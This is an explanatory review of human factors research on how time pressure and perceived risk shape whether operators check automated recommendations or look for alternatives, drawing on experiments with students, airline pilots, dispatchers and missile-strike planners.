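# How time pressure and perceived risk affect whether operators check automated recommendations

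## What it means to check a recommendation or look for alternatives

People who run power grids, fly aircraft or command warships often work with a decision aid, an automated system that proposes a diagnosis or an action and leaves the decision to a person. Some aids apply fixed rules and others have learned from data, but both kinds are usually right and sometimes wrong, and checking a recommendation takes time. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have run experiments on this problem for several decades. Much of their work concerns time pressure and perceived risk, which is how likely and how bad the operator believes the consequences of a wrong decision to be.

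Suppose an alarm alerts an operator in the control room of a city's electricity grid that a transformer is overheating, and the aid recommends cutting the supply to one district to reduce the transformer's load. The operator can follow the recommendation. She can first find out whether the transformer is overheating by reading a second temperature sensor or phoning the crew at the substation. Or she can look for another way to reduce the load, such as sending part of it over a neighbouring line.

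Accepting a recommendation means acting on it, whether or not the operator looks at anything else. Checking, or verification, means using evidence other than the recommendation and the aid's stated reasons to find out whether the recommendation is right. If the aid gives a faulty sensor's reading as its reason, studying that reading won't reveal the fault, but comparing it with a second sensor's would. Exploration means generating or examining options other than the recommended one.

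Looking for alternatives can be worthwhile even when the recommendation is sound. Suppose a transformer is hot and the aid recommends cutting the supply, which would save it. A check would confirm the advice, but rerouting the load would also save the transformer, and nobody would lose power. If the blackout does 40 units of harm and rerouting does 10, choosing to reroute avoids 30 units of harm. If the operator sees a 30% chance that a search will find this option, the search is worth 0.3 × 30 = 9 units on average, before subtracting the value of her time. This calculation doesn't depend on the chance that the aid is wrong, so an operator with a flawless fault detector may have good reason to look for alternatives even if she has no reason to check its advice.

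### Errors, bias and complacency

An operator who relies on the aid for everything can make two kinds of error. She makes a commission error if she follows a wrong recommendation, for example by blacking out a district because a failed sensor gave the aid a false reading. She makes an omission error if she misses a problem because the aid did not report it, for example when a transformer burns out and no alarm sounds.

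Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on omission and commission errors and on the two habits behind them, automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is using the aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. They found that automation bias leads to both kinds of error when the aid is imperfect, and that it affects novices, experts and teams. Complacency is monitoring or checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. It appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Earlier researchers had mostly studied the two habits separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both.

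Their conclusions about remedies were discouraging. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, they wrote, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

By definition, an operator who skips a check is complacent only if the check was worth making. Researchers therefore cannot identify complacency from the number of skipped checks alone. They also need some account of how much checking the situation called for.

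### How researchers measure checking

The most direct way to measure checking is to record what evidence the operator opens. In a computer simulation, experimenters can hide each reading behind a click and log the clicks, as in the simulated life-support plant described later. They can also charge operators to see the evidence and record who pays, as in a later experiment on uncrewed vehicles. Exploration can be measured by counting the alternatives that a person opens, enters into the system or names aloud.

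The time an operator spends before accepting a recommendation is easy to record but hard to interpret. A long pause may be a careful check or hesitation, and a short one may mean that the operator skipped the evidence or read it quickly.

The agreement rate, the share of recommendations that a person accepts, is the easiest measure to collect, but it cannot replace any of the others. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations and 10 of them are wrong. A careful operator checks every one, rejects the 10 errors and accepts the remaining 90. Her colleague checks nothing and rejects 10 at random. Both have an agreement rate of 90%, but the colleague follows nine wrong recommendations on average, while the careful operator follows none. If the aid is right throughout an experiment, a perfect checker and someone who accepts everything unchecked will both score 100%.

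Asking people how much they trust an aid can also miss what they then do. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sorted the available measures of trust into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals such as neural activity. They treat trust as an attitude, a willingness to rely on something when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it. The model they use separates this attitude from both perceived risk and actual reliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a review, reports that falls in reported trust do not consistently bring matching changes in reliance, and that comparatively few studies have directly measured reliance after an aid's performance got worse.

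### Deadlines, queues and losses that grow

Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, define time pressure as the urgency to decide within a limited period. According to their overview of the literature, people under time pressure attend to the most conspicuous cues and decide on less evidence. Time pressure also causes stress, which makes people consider fewer alternatives and hold more firmly to their first choice. It could therefore reduce both checking and the search for alternatives.

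But "a limited period" covers quite different situations. The grid operator may have a fixed deadline, such as sixty seconds before an automatic switch disconnects the transformer, and can use the time until then as she pleases. Or alarms may arrive quickly, none with its own deadline, so that each minute she spends on one leaves less time for the twenty others waiting. Or the loss may grow with delay, because damage to the transformer increases every second it stays hot.

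These conditions give operators different reasons to skip a check. Under a deadline, a check does no harm if it can be finished in time and is useless otherwise. When work arrives quickly, a check takes time away from other tasks, and Parasuraman and Manzey place complacency in this setting. When the loss grows over time, even a check that the operator can easily complete adds to the loss, by an amount that depends on how long the check takes.

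An experimental result from one of these settings may therefore not hold in another. In *Decision making in a dynamic task environment*, Kerstholt (1992) noted that earlier researchers had created time pressure only through deadlines. Participants in those studies worked faster, gave more weight to negative evidence and took fewer risks. Kerstholt's own participants faced a loss that drew closer at different speeds, and they took more risks.

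### When a check is worth its time

A simple rule shows how these considerations fit together. It is an illustration, and no operator works it out at the console. It compares checking a recommendation with accepting it outright, and it needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the advice is wrong.
- d is the chance that the check reveals the error when there is one.
- L is the loss that the operator then avoids.
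- f is the chance that the check leads her to overturn good advice.
- M is the loss from doing so.
- c is the cost of the time that the check takes.

A check pays when

p·d·L − (1−p)·f·M > c

and when it also fits in the time left. The first term is the average gain from catching errors. The second is the average harm from rejecting advice that was right.

Suppose an aid is wrong one time in ten (p = 0.1). Checking catches 80% of its errors (d = 0.8), each caught error saves 100 units (L = 100), and the check never overturns good advice (f = 0). The benefit of checking is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 units. If the delay causes a loss of 2 units, checking leaves a net gain of 6. If the delay causes a loss of 15, the operator does better to accept the recommendation without checking. For a ten-second check during which the loss grows steadily, these delays correspond to damage of 0.2 and 1.5 units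 per second. The aid is equally reliable in both cases, so an operator who checks only when damage grows at the slower rate gives no grounds for calling her complacent.

In the other example, the aid is wrong only one time in twenty (p = 0.05). The check catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 10% of good recommendations, and both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 100. The benefit is then 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 and the harm is 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.5, for a net result of −6.5, so the check would make matters worse even if it took no time or effort. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong and the check catches 30 of them, but it also overturns 95 of the 950 that are right. A check of this quality helps only if the aid is wrong more than one time in seven.

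"Always verify" is bad advice when the operator's own evidence is poor and the aid is good. In that case, she needs a better check or a stricter standard for overriding the aid based on a weak one.

The two examples also respond differently to higher stakes. In the example with f = 0, doubling L to 200 raises the benefit to 16, which makes a check with a cost of 15 just worth making, so greater danger can offset greater hurry. In the example with the unreliable check, doubling both L and M lowers the benefit from −6.5 to −13. Whether an operator who perceives more risk should check more therefore depends on what the check can tell her and on which mistake the danger makes worse.

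The rule leaves out several things. If p is high enough, ignoring the aid may be better than either accepting its recommendation or checking it. Checking also teaches the operator how reliable the aid is, which helps with later decisions. And she has to act on her beliefs about p and d, which may be far from the true values.

### The quick test

Experienced people do not seem to decide by such calculations. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, studied interviews with US naval officers about nine incidents in which they had to decide whether to engage a contact whose intentions they did not know. In their account, an officer first recognises a familiar pattern. For example, a fast, low aircraft heading for the ship from an unfriendly country looks like an attack. The officer may then question that reading. It may be incomplete, because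 speed and altitude suggest a military aircraft but do not reveal hostile intent. The evidence may conflict, as when the heading suggests an attack but the slow speed suggests a routine patrol. Or the reading may depend on an unexamined assumption, such as that the aircraft is close enough to have detected the ship.

The officer uses what Cohen and colleagues call the quick test to decide whether to start on any of this. He holds back his first response and thinks critically when the consequences of delay are acceptable, the situation is uncertain or novel, and an error would be serious. He stops when the risks of further delay outweigh the possible benefits of more thought. For a fuller description of the model, Cohen and colleagues refer readers to works including *Trust in Decision Aids* (1997), by Cohen, Parasuraman, Serfaty and Andes.

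Applied to automated advice, the quick test resembles the rule above. The cost of delay corresponds to c, uncertainty to p and the cost of an error to L. The three conditions leave out the quality of the check itself, which determined the result in the second example. All three must also hold, so someone who applied them literally would not question a recommendation in a routine situation, however serious an error might be. Under the expected-value rule, a large L can make up for a small p. With p = 0.01, L = 1,000, and d and f as in the first example, the benefit is again 8. This matters for operators of reliable aids, because almost everything such an aid recommends looks routine. Cohen and colleagues also state the test more generally, as a comparison of the expected benefits of critical thinking with its costs, and in that form it differs little from the expected-value rule.

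They would still object to the rule as a description of how people think. They argue that decision theory reduces every kind of doubt to one probability, while an experienced officer treats conflicting evidence as a sign that one of his assumptions is false and tries to find out which one. They seem right about the psychology, but the rule can still be used for the narrower purpose of judging afterwards whether a check was worth making.

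### How a faster decline changes requests for information

Kerstholt's two experiments tested whether people gather evidence differently when a loss approaches faster. The task involved no automated aid, so the results bear on the decision to consult evidence before acting, but not on trust in a recommendation. In each experiment, 20 students from the University of Utrecht watched a graph of an imaginary runner's fitness, which started at 100 and at times began to fall. Dehydration, overheating or an overloaded heart caused a third of the declines, and without the right treatment the runner collapsed when fitness reached zero. In the other two thirds, the runner recovered without treatment. The students did not know these proportions.

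At any moment a student could treat the runner, ask for information or wait. Asking the runner how she felt took two seconds, and an exact measurement took four. Time pressure depended on the speed of the decline, which was 0.5, 1 or 2 points per second.

Kerstholt calculated beforehand what a sensible person would do, assuming that each piece of information takes five seconds to obtain and each treatment takes ten. Someone who requests information at fitness levels of 75, 50 and 25 never loses a runner, but spends an average of 13.3 seconds per decline on information and treatment. Someone who waits until the level reaches 25 spends only 6.7 seconds. Waiting is safe when the decline is slow, but it leads to collapse in one in nine declines at the medium speed and one in three at the fast speed. People should therefore wait unless time is short.

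In the first experiment, the students did not do this. They made their first request at the same fitness level whatever the speed, although a request at level 50 leaves 100 seconds before collapse in the slow condition and only 25 in the fast one. They made up part of the difference by working faster once they had the relevant information, but not enough to prevent more collapses. They calculated the treatment dose no less accurately when they worked faster, so time spent is a poor measure of care.

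| | Slow decline | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds from information to treatment, experiment 1 | 12.7 | 11.0 | 7.8 |
| Seconds from information to treatment, experiment 2 | 13.3 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Runners saved, experiment 1 | 95% | 88% | 78% |
| Runners saved, experiment 2 | 97% | 87% | 76% |

Most collapses happened because the student started asking too late. In the fast condition of the first experiment, however, 35% happened because the student asked the quick question too early. The runner noticed her symptoms only once her fitness had dropped to about 60, so the reassuring answer these students received meant nothing. In the terms of the rule, they had incurred c for a check whose d was close to zero.

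Kerstholt suspected that the incentives explained the late requests. The first experiment offered a bonus of 50 guilders to the student who lost the least time, and the surest way to save time was to ask nothing during harmless declines. In the second experiment, students therefore paid 5 guilders for a collapse, 0.25 for the quick question and 0.50 for the exact measurement, and earned 2.50 for a correct treatment. These students asked earlier when the decline was faster. Time pressure therefore does not automatically suppress the search for evidence, and how people pay for information and mistakes seems to affect when they look. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from comparing two small groups in separate experiments.

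Even the earlier requests came too late. The share of runners saved fell about as steeply as before, and in the fast condition the students lost an average of 1.18 guilders per decline. Kerstholt calculated that exact measurements at levels 75, 50 and 25 would have cost them 0.17 guilders. The students never saw a running total of their earnings, so they had little chance to discover that asking sooner would have saved them money.

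## Airline pilots diagnosing faults in the cockpit

Unlike Kerstholt's students, airline pilots have several automated aids, which detect faults, alert the crew and often give instructions for handling them. The crew could also work out the same things from gauges and displays. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran experiments with NASA on what people do when an automated aid conflicts with the instruments.

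Skitka's final report to NASA on part of this work, *Automation*, describes a flight task that 80 undergraduates performed on a desktop computer. Each student kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft's symbol passed certain points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. If a gauge entered its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button before the gauge reset. Half of the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

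There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong direction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong directions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

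The aid improved performance overall. Students who had both the aid and a set of perfect gauges scored 88.7, only slightly more than the 88 they would have scored by always pressing the button the aid named without checking anything else.

Overconfidence in the aid does not explain this, because the students guessed on average that its directions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. However, students who thought it made more mistakes followed fewer of its wrong directions (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka concludes the opposite, that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but that doesn't fit a measure based on estimated failures.

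The experiment cannot show whether the students were complacent, because it did not specify how much a missed event or poor tracking mattered. Still, the students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it and found the task no easier, so they seem to have gained little from neglecting the gauges.

### Failing to look, or looking and not believing

The computer recorded which buttons the students pressed but not where they looked. A student who followed a wrong instruction from the aid may never have glanced at the gauge, or may have read it and believed the aid anyway.

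Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft after a loud bang. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied how often the computer was right (90%, 80% or 50% of the time), how often the gauges were right (the same three rates), and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

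Most students chose the more reliable source. On average across all choices, they showed no preference for the computer, and the distance to the airport made no difference. Skitka concluded that people who follow bad advice in the flight task have probably not looked at the gauges, since people who are shown the readings use them sensibly.

She also noticed that individual scores clustered around +0.33 and −0.33, on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). She took this as a sign that some people systematically favour computers and others favour gauges, but the clusters may simply reflect how students broke ties. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 versions. A student who chose the more reliable source in the other 12 would score 6/18, or +0.33, by siding with the computer in every tie, and −0.33 by siding with the gauges.

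In two further scenarios, one source recommended action and the other implied doing nothing. In the first, 61 students decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor. They chose to shut it down about 68% of the time when only the computer indicated a shutdown, and about 69% of the time when only the gauges did. The preference for shutting down was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the second, 69 students considered a car with a possible engine fault, and were more willing to pull over in a safe neighbourhood than in a dangerous one. Perceived risk moved people towards whichever action seemed to avoid the danger, regardless of how reliable the source was.

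The scenarios support Skitka's conclusion only indirectly. Students had exact reliability figures and unlimited time, neither of which the flight task offered. They also had no way to seek more evidence, so the scenarios cannot show whether danger makes people check more.

### A second crew member and a reminder to verify

If people fail to look, a second person or a reminder might help. Skitka tested both with 144 students, who did the same flying task either alone (48 students) or in pairs (48 pairs). In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the instruments and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every direction from the aid.

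The crews also received different training. Some learned that they could check the aid's directions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they had to. A third group learned that they had to check, and also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

In *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), a study published in an aviation psychology journal, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directions. Neither having a second person nor seeing the "Verify" prompt significantly changed either number. Crews told they could check followed 3.84 wrong directions, and crews told they must check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Only explaining the errors to crews reliably reduced the number, to 2.59. Even those crews followed 43% of the wrong directions, and they missed as many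 unannounced events as the others.

This result is slightly more hopeful than Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias, but the two are compatible because training reduced the errors without eliminating them. The second crew member's failure to help is harder to interpret, because the students had no experience of working as a crew and the co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems competing for their attention. A parallel NASA study with professional crews also found automation bias, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped.

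### What professional pilots checked and remembered

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave similar problems to pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which electronic screens have replaced most of the dials. During simulated flights, the automation failed in ways that could lead to both kinds of error. The researchers examined whether pilots checked what the automation was doing, as well as the results of that checking.

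The experimenters tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did verify it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may cause people to check, or careful pilots may both feel accountable and check. Because trying to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, there is some reason to suspect the second explanation.

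In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) describes false recall by pilots in both this study and a later one with crews. Pilots who had shut down an engine because of an apparent fire justified the decision by recalling several confirming indicators that had not been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory, and suggests that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. This makes it harder to tell whether pilots failed to check a display or checked it and disbelieved it, because they may also look at it without taking in what it shows. Researchers therefore can't find out what pilots checked simply by asking them afterwards.

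### Ninety-three pilots and six scenarios

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Mosier, Sethi and colleagues, 2007) made time pressure a central variable; the experiments described so far had not studied it. The researchers gave 93 regional airline pilots six scenarios. In each one, the pilot received some initial information, called up more, and then gave a diagnosis and a decision. This let the researchers measure how pilots searched for information as well as how accurate their diagnoses were.

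Researchers compared airline pilots' performance in diagnosing faults with and without time pressure. They also examined how conflicting information affected the pilots, and whether it mattered if the initial information came from an automated system or another source.

Time pressure strongly impaired both pilots' search for information and the accuracy of their diagnoses, and conflicting information made these effects worse. In Mosier's later account, pilots generally responded to a conflict by taking longer, checking more information and double-checking more of it. When they had to hurry, they searched significantly less thoroughly and tended to miss relevant information, which made their diagnoses less accurate.

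Hurrying a familiar calculation, as Kerstholt's students did without losing accuracy, seems to be less damaging than leaving out some of the evidence.

The pilots' response to conflict makes sense under the rule in the previous section, because a conflict raises the chance that the first interpretation is wrong and so makes a check more valuable. Time pressure increases the drawbacks of checking, so even a pilot who weighs the benefits and drawbacks perfectly should be expected to lose some accuracy. The experiment shows that hurried diagnoses are worse, but showing that pilots hurried too much would also require knowing what harm a longer search would have done in flight.

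Mosier discusses a 1992 crash near Strasbourg that illustrates why an incomplete search can be so dangerous in a modern cockpit. The pilots of an Airbus A320 apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the control unit was in a different mode, in which the setting "−33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft flew into a mountain. A pilot who glanced back at the setting would have seen the digits he expected. To discover the error, he had to compare them with the active mode or the actual rate of descent. Mosier argues that much of a pilot's checking now involves such comparisons. Each display may be accurate, and the error becomes visible only when the pilot compares several.

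Pilots in the 2007 study also reported how confident they were. Their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right, and pilots who had looked at less information tended to be more confident. Perhaps confident pilots stop searching early, or perhaps a longer search turns up complications that make a pilot less sure. Either way, feeling certain is a poor guide to when to stop searching. This is a problem for Cohen and colleagues' quick test, in which an officer thinks further only if the situation seems uncertain or novel to him. Under that test, a pilot who has seen too little to have doubts would act at once.

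Mosier and colleagues concluded that airlines should train pilots to follow a consistent and thorough diagnostic process as standard procedure. That seems reasonable, but the student crew study suggests that telling crews to verify will not be enough. The procedure would at least have to specify which displays to compare and leave out those a hurried crew can do without.

### Why the source of the first cue may not have mattered

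The researchers were surprised that the source of the initial information had no effect on any of their measures. Pilots who began with information from an automated system searched as much and diagnosed as accurately as those who began with information from elsewhere.

An automated first cue did not shorten the search, even when time was short. This suggests that time pressure shortens every kind of search, since a special deference to machines would be expected to shorten the search after an automated cue, perhaps most of all under time pressure. A hurried pilot may settle too early on a machine's diagnosis for the same reason that she would settle too early on a colleague's remark or an odd noise. One would expect this from Neerincx and colleagues' overview of time pressure, in which people attend to conspicuous cues and hold on to their first choice, even without considering automation.

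The student flight task, in which students with an aid missed far more of the unannounced events than students without one, appears to conflict with that explanation, but it concerns a different stage of the work. The students had to notice that something needed attention, and those with an aid could rely on it to alert them. The pilots in the 2007 scenarios already knew that they had something to diagnose. Automation may well make people less likely to start looking but have little influence on how far they look once they have started. The engine-fire scenario is also consistent with this, since students who had both sources in front of them showed no preference for the computer.

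The 2007 result is good evidence that hurried pilots search less, but weaker evidence that they would treat an aid's advice on what to do like advice from anyone else. The study could have missed an effect, especially a modest one. Initial information about a fault also differs from a recommendation. A pilot told "Engine 1 is on fire" has reason to diagnose the fault, whereas one told "shut down engine 1" could act without doing so.

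### Recovering without a diagnosis

Unlike the other 2007 study, *Flight Deck Disturbance Management* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2007) observed pilots without asking them for a diagnosis. Twelve airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulator flight alongside a second pilot who was working with the experimenters. The flight included three difficult tasks and events involving the automation, which the researchers chose because they were likely to lead pilots into mistakes or misjudgements. The researchers compared each pilot's behaviour with an ideal sequence of steps for handling the event, then interviewed the pilots to assess their understanding of the systems.

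The pilots seldom followed the ideal sequence. They were often slow to notice that something had gone wrong, and once they did, they rarely tried to find out why. They often used general-purpose recovery methods that were inefficient for the specific problem. They also relied on high levels of automation to deal with the consequences of an error, even though the trouble had arisen in their interaction with the automation.

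Nikolic and Sarter attribute the lack of diagnosis to the urgency of the situation and gaps in the pilots' knowledge. Skipping the diagnosis can be sensible when an aircraft is leaving its intended path, because the crew can restore the path first and look for the cause later. But a pilot who doesn't know how two modes differ will learn little from reading the mode display, so her check has a low chance of revealing the error however much time she has.

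The study had 12 pilots and no comparison flight without time pressure, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed. It adds to the larger experiment by studying pilots who had to keep flying while they dealt with the problem. Its results suggest that pilots in those conditions may never start looking for an explanation, rather than start and stop early.

### From the simulator to real flight

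Pilots in an experiment may check more than they would on an ordinary flight, because volunteers for a study of fault diagnosis expect faults. The aid in the student task failed on 12 of 100 events, while Mosier describes the data in a modern cockpit as almost perfectly reliable when the relevant indicators agree. When failures are rare, each check is less valuable and pilots get fewer reminders that failures happen.

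Other differences work in the opposite direction. Shutting down the wrong engine in an experiment endangers nobody, so participants have less reason to check carefully. They can also ignore an experimenter's request to be quick without consequence, whereas in a real emergency, such as a fire or a fuel shortage, both a slow diagnosis and a wrong one may be dangerous. It is hard to say which of these influences is stronger, so the finding that time pressure reduces search is more likely to carry over to real flight than any particular error rate.

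Reports of real incidents offer a partial check on the experiments. Mosier cites a study of such reports that she and Jacobson published in 2004. Pilots who described equipment problems were more likely to mention checking and cross-checking their indicators, while those who described traffic problems in good visibility tended to say they had reacted to familiar patterns. This suggests that pilots in real flight adapt their checking to the kind of problem. But incident reports depend on pilots' memories, and the pilots in the simulator sincerely remembered indicators that were never there.

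## Flight routes and strike plans suggested by a computer

The pilots in Mosier and colleagues' experiments had to work out what had gone wrong, whereas a crew with thunderstorms across its path already knows the problem and has to find a way around it. If a computer proposes a route, the crew may accept it without looking for a better one, so considering other routes matters as much here as checking the proposed one.

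Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied this with 30 airline pilots, who had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying behind them. The pilots used a planning tool that displayed current and forecast weather on a map and listed the arrival time, remaining fuel and distance for up to four routes. Ten pilots worked with each of three versions:

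- The sketching version let the pilot draw a route by clicking on navigational points. The computer filled in altitudes, fuel and times but proposed no routes.
- The on-request version also let him set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these tools and also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case, based on limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

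Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. Pilots with the automatic version were told that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

The pilots weren't in a hurry. The session lasted three hours, about half of it training, and Layton and colleagues describe no deadline or penalty for delay. Any differences between the versions come from how the tool presented routes, and they don't show how time pressure affects checking.

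### A route between two storms

In the third case, the aircraft had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio, and thunderstorms were scattered over a large area ahead. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. When set to allow no turbulence or precipitation, the computer proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged, but the computer treated the forecast as certain and so counted the gap as clear. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer proposed a western route, which the researchers considered much better.

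| Out of 10 pilots | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worked out more than one kind of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out more than one kind of route, even though they already had a route in front of them (second row of the table). At least three of the four who accepted the poor suggestion had therefore examined an alternative. The count somewhat favors this group, because a pilot who started with an eastern route on his screen had to add only a western one, while a sketching pilot had to draw both.

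The next steps several of these pilots took explain the result better than the amount of exploration does. They produced a western route and rejected it only because moderate turbulence was predicted at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. They saw no other candidate, so they went back to the computer's route, but they did not verify it by asking what would happen on that route if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just selected.

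Drawing their own routes did not always prevent this. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route picked one navigational point at a time, steering away from the nearest storm each time, and never compared whole routes. He too said later that the western route was clearly preferable. Another sketching pilot went east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

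*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the study of pilots, states that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. The counts were four pilots and one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.30). The three poor choices among pilots who had to request a suggestion also weaken the idea that the damage comes from showing one unasked. The think-aloud records are better evidence than the count of poor choices, and the first case provides firmer numbers.

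### How a finished route changed the reading of the weather

The first case was a flight from Portland to the Chicago area with a solid line of storms across the route. All 30 pilots went north. Nine of the ten pilots in each of the two groups given computer-generated routes chose the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes drew that one, and six stayed farther from the storm (p < 0.004 for the difference between groups).

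Layton and colleagues attribute this to what each pilot had to do. A pilot sketching a northern route had to choose where to turn back towards his destination, so he zoomed in on the map and could see that the earlier turn passed close to the forecast storm. Several pilots then wondered aloud whether the storm might move further north than predicted. Pilots who received a complete route mostly looked at it on a map of the whole country, often without displaying the network of airways, and concluded that it looked fine.

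Both kinds of pilot had the same weather data and mostly opened the same displays. In this case, nine, ten and nine pilots in the three groups looked at the radar. The only clear difference in display use was that five pilots with the automatic version displayed the airways, compared with ten and nine in the other groups. The pilots differed mainly in what they were trying to learn from the radar, which a log of opened displays would not have shown.

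For this reason Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow a label to explain anything. They expected that suggestions might distract pilots from the uncertainty in a forecast, and built the Cheyenne case to test this, but they admit they did not foresee the same problem in the Portland flight. They had looked at the computer's route and thought it was fine, much as their pilots did.

In the Portland case, the computer's route was fine, and so were the more cautious ones. Computer suggestions helped in the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet. Four of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own routes went south around a storm, into headwinds. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern one. Three of the ten never opened the wind display. Of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer, 19 went north.

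The effect of a suggestion on how much pilots explored varied from case to case. On the Portland flight, four of the ten sketching pilots worked out both a northern and a southern route, and none of the other 20 did. On the Oakland flight, the numbers were eight with sketching, five on request and four with the automatic version. In the fourth case, with a single storm near Dallas, they were six, five and nine. Pilots may stop when a suggestion looks obviously good and keep looking when it seems doubtful. Alternatively, pilots in the automatic group may have learned to look further, since the number who explored rose from zero to four to nine and stayed there, in the order in which they saw the cases.

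Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights and follow their progress. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, drew on the results from both dispatchers and pilots. They concluded that a suggestion shown early in a person's own work on a problem influences how that person assesses the situation and evaluates the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly push the person towards a poor decision. Dispatchers plan routes for a living, so the effect does not seem to come only from giving pilots an unfamiliar job.

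There is little comparable evidence from daily operations. The magazine Aerospace America reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from a route-planning program called Flyways during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. This acceptance rate does not show how many of the suggestions they checked.

### New orders with ninety seconds left

Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, put participants under time pressure as they planned missile strikes. Participants matched missiles on ships to a list of missions, which outnumbered the missiles. Each mission required particular navigation equipment and a particular warhead. Within those limits, they were supposed to serve high-priority missions first, choose missiles with a good chance of hitting, and favour ships that were due back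 in port soon. An automatic matching function could produce a whole plan that met the equipment and warhead requirements, but the researchers told participants during training that this plan was usually not the best available.

The analysis covered 16 people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each completed two five-minute scenarios. In one, nothing changed. In the other, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving the participant 90 seconds to plan again.

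The odds of making more calls to the matching function were twice as high in the scenario with the new orders (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). For example, doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance of calling the function at all to about 67%. The quality of the final plans did not differ reliably between the scenarios.

Time pressure may explain the extra calls, but the new orders also made the existing plan obsolete, so even a planner with an hour left would have had reason to run the function again. Boussemart and colleagues found similar use of the function in the first three and a half minutes of the two scenarios, which makes it unlikely that one scenario was harder from the start. But to separate the effect of time pressure from the need to replan, the experiment would have needed a group that received the same orders with plenty of time left.

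The researchers also looked for a change of strategy by comparing how often three recurring sequences of actions occurred. Together the sequences made up about 85% of all interactions, and none changed significantly in frequency. This is weak evidence that strategy stayed the same. One of the sequences was selecting a criterion, calling the matching function and evaluating the result, so it should have become more common as calls to the function increased. The lack of a detectable rise suggests that the analysis could not pick up modest changes in 16 people. Many of them also seem to have been still learning the task, since they did better in whichever scenario came second.

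In interviews afterwards, several participants said they should have used the function when the new orders came, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others had refused to use it because they did not know the algorithm or disliked the idea of a suboptimal plan. The researchers had the impression that these people suffered most from the change. The best score in the high-pressure scenario went to someone who considered the function good enough, ran it after the new orders, and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles by hand. Time pressure can therefore keep people from using an aid that would help, even though it can also push them towards using one.

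### More plans from the same aid

A planner who calls the function three times may have three plans to compare. Comparing them is a kind of exploration, but it differs from working out a plan without the function, because all three plans rest on the same data and assumptions.

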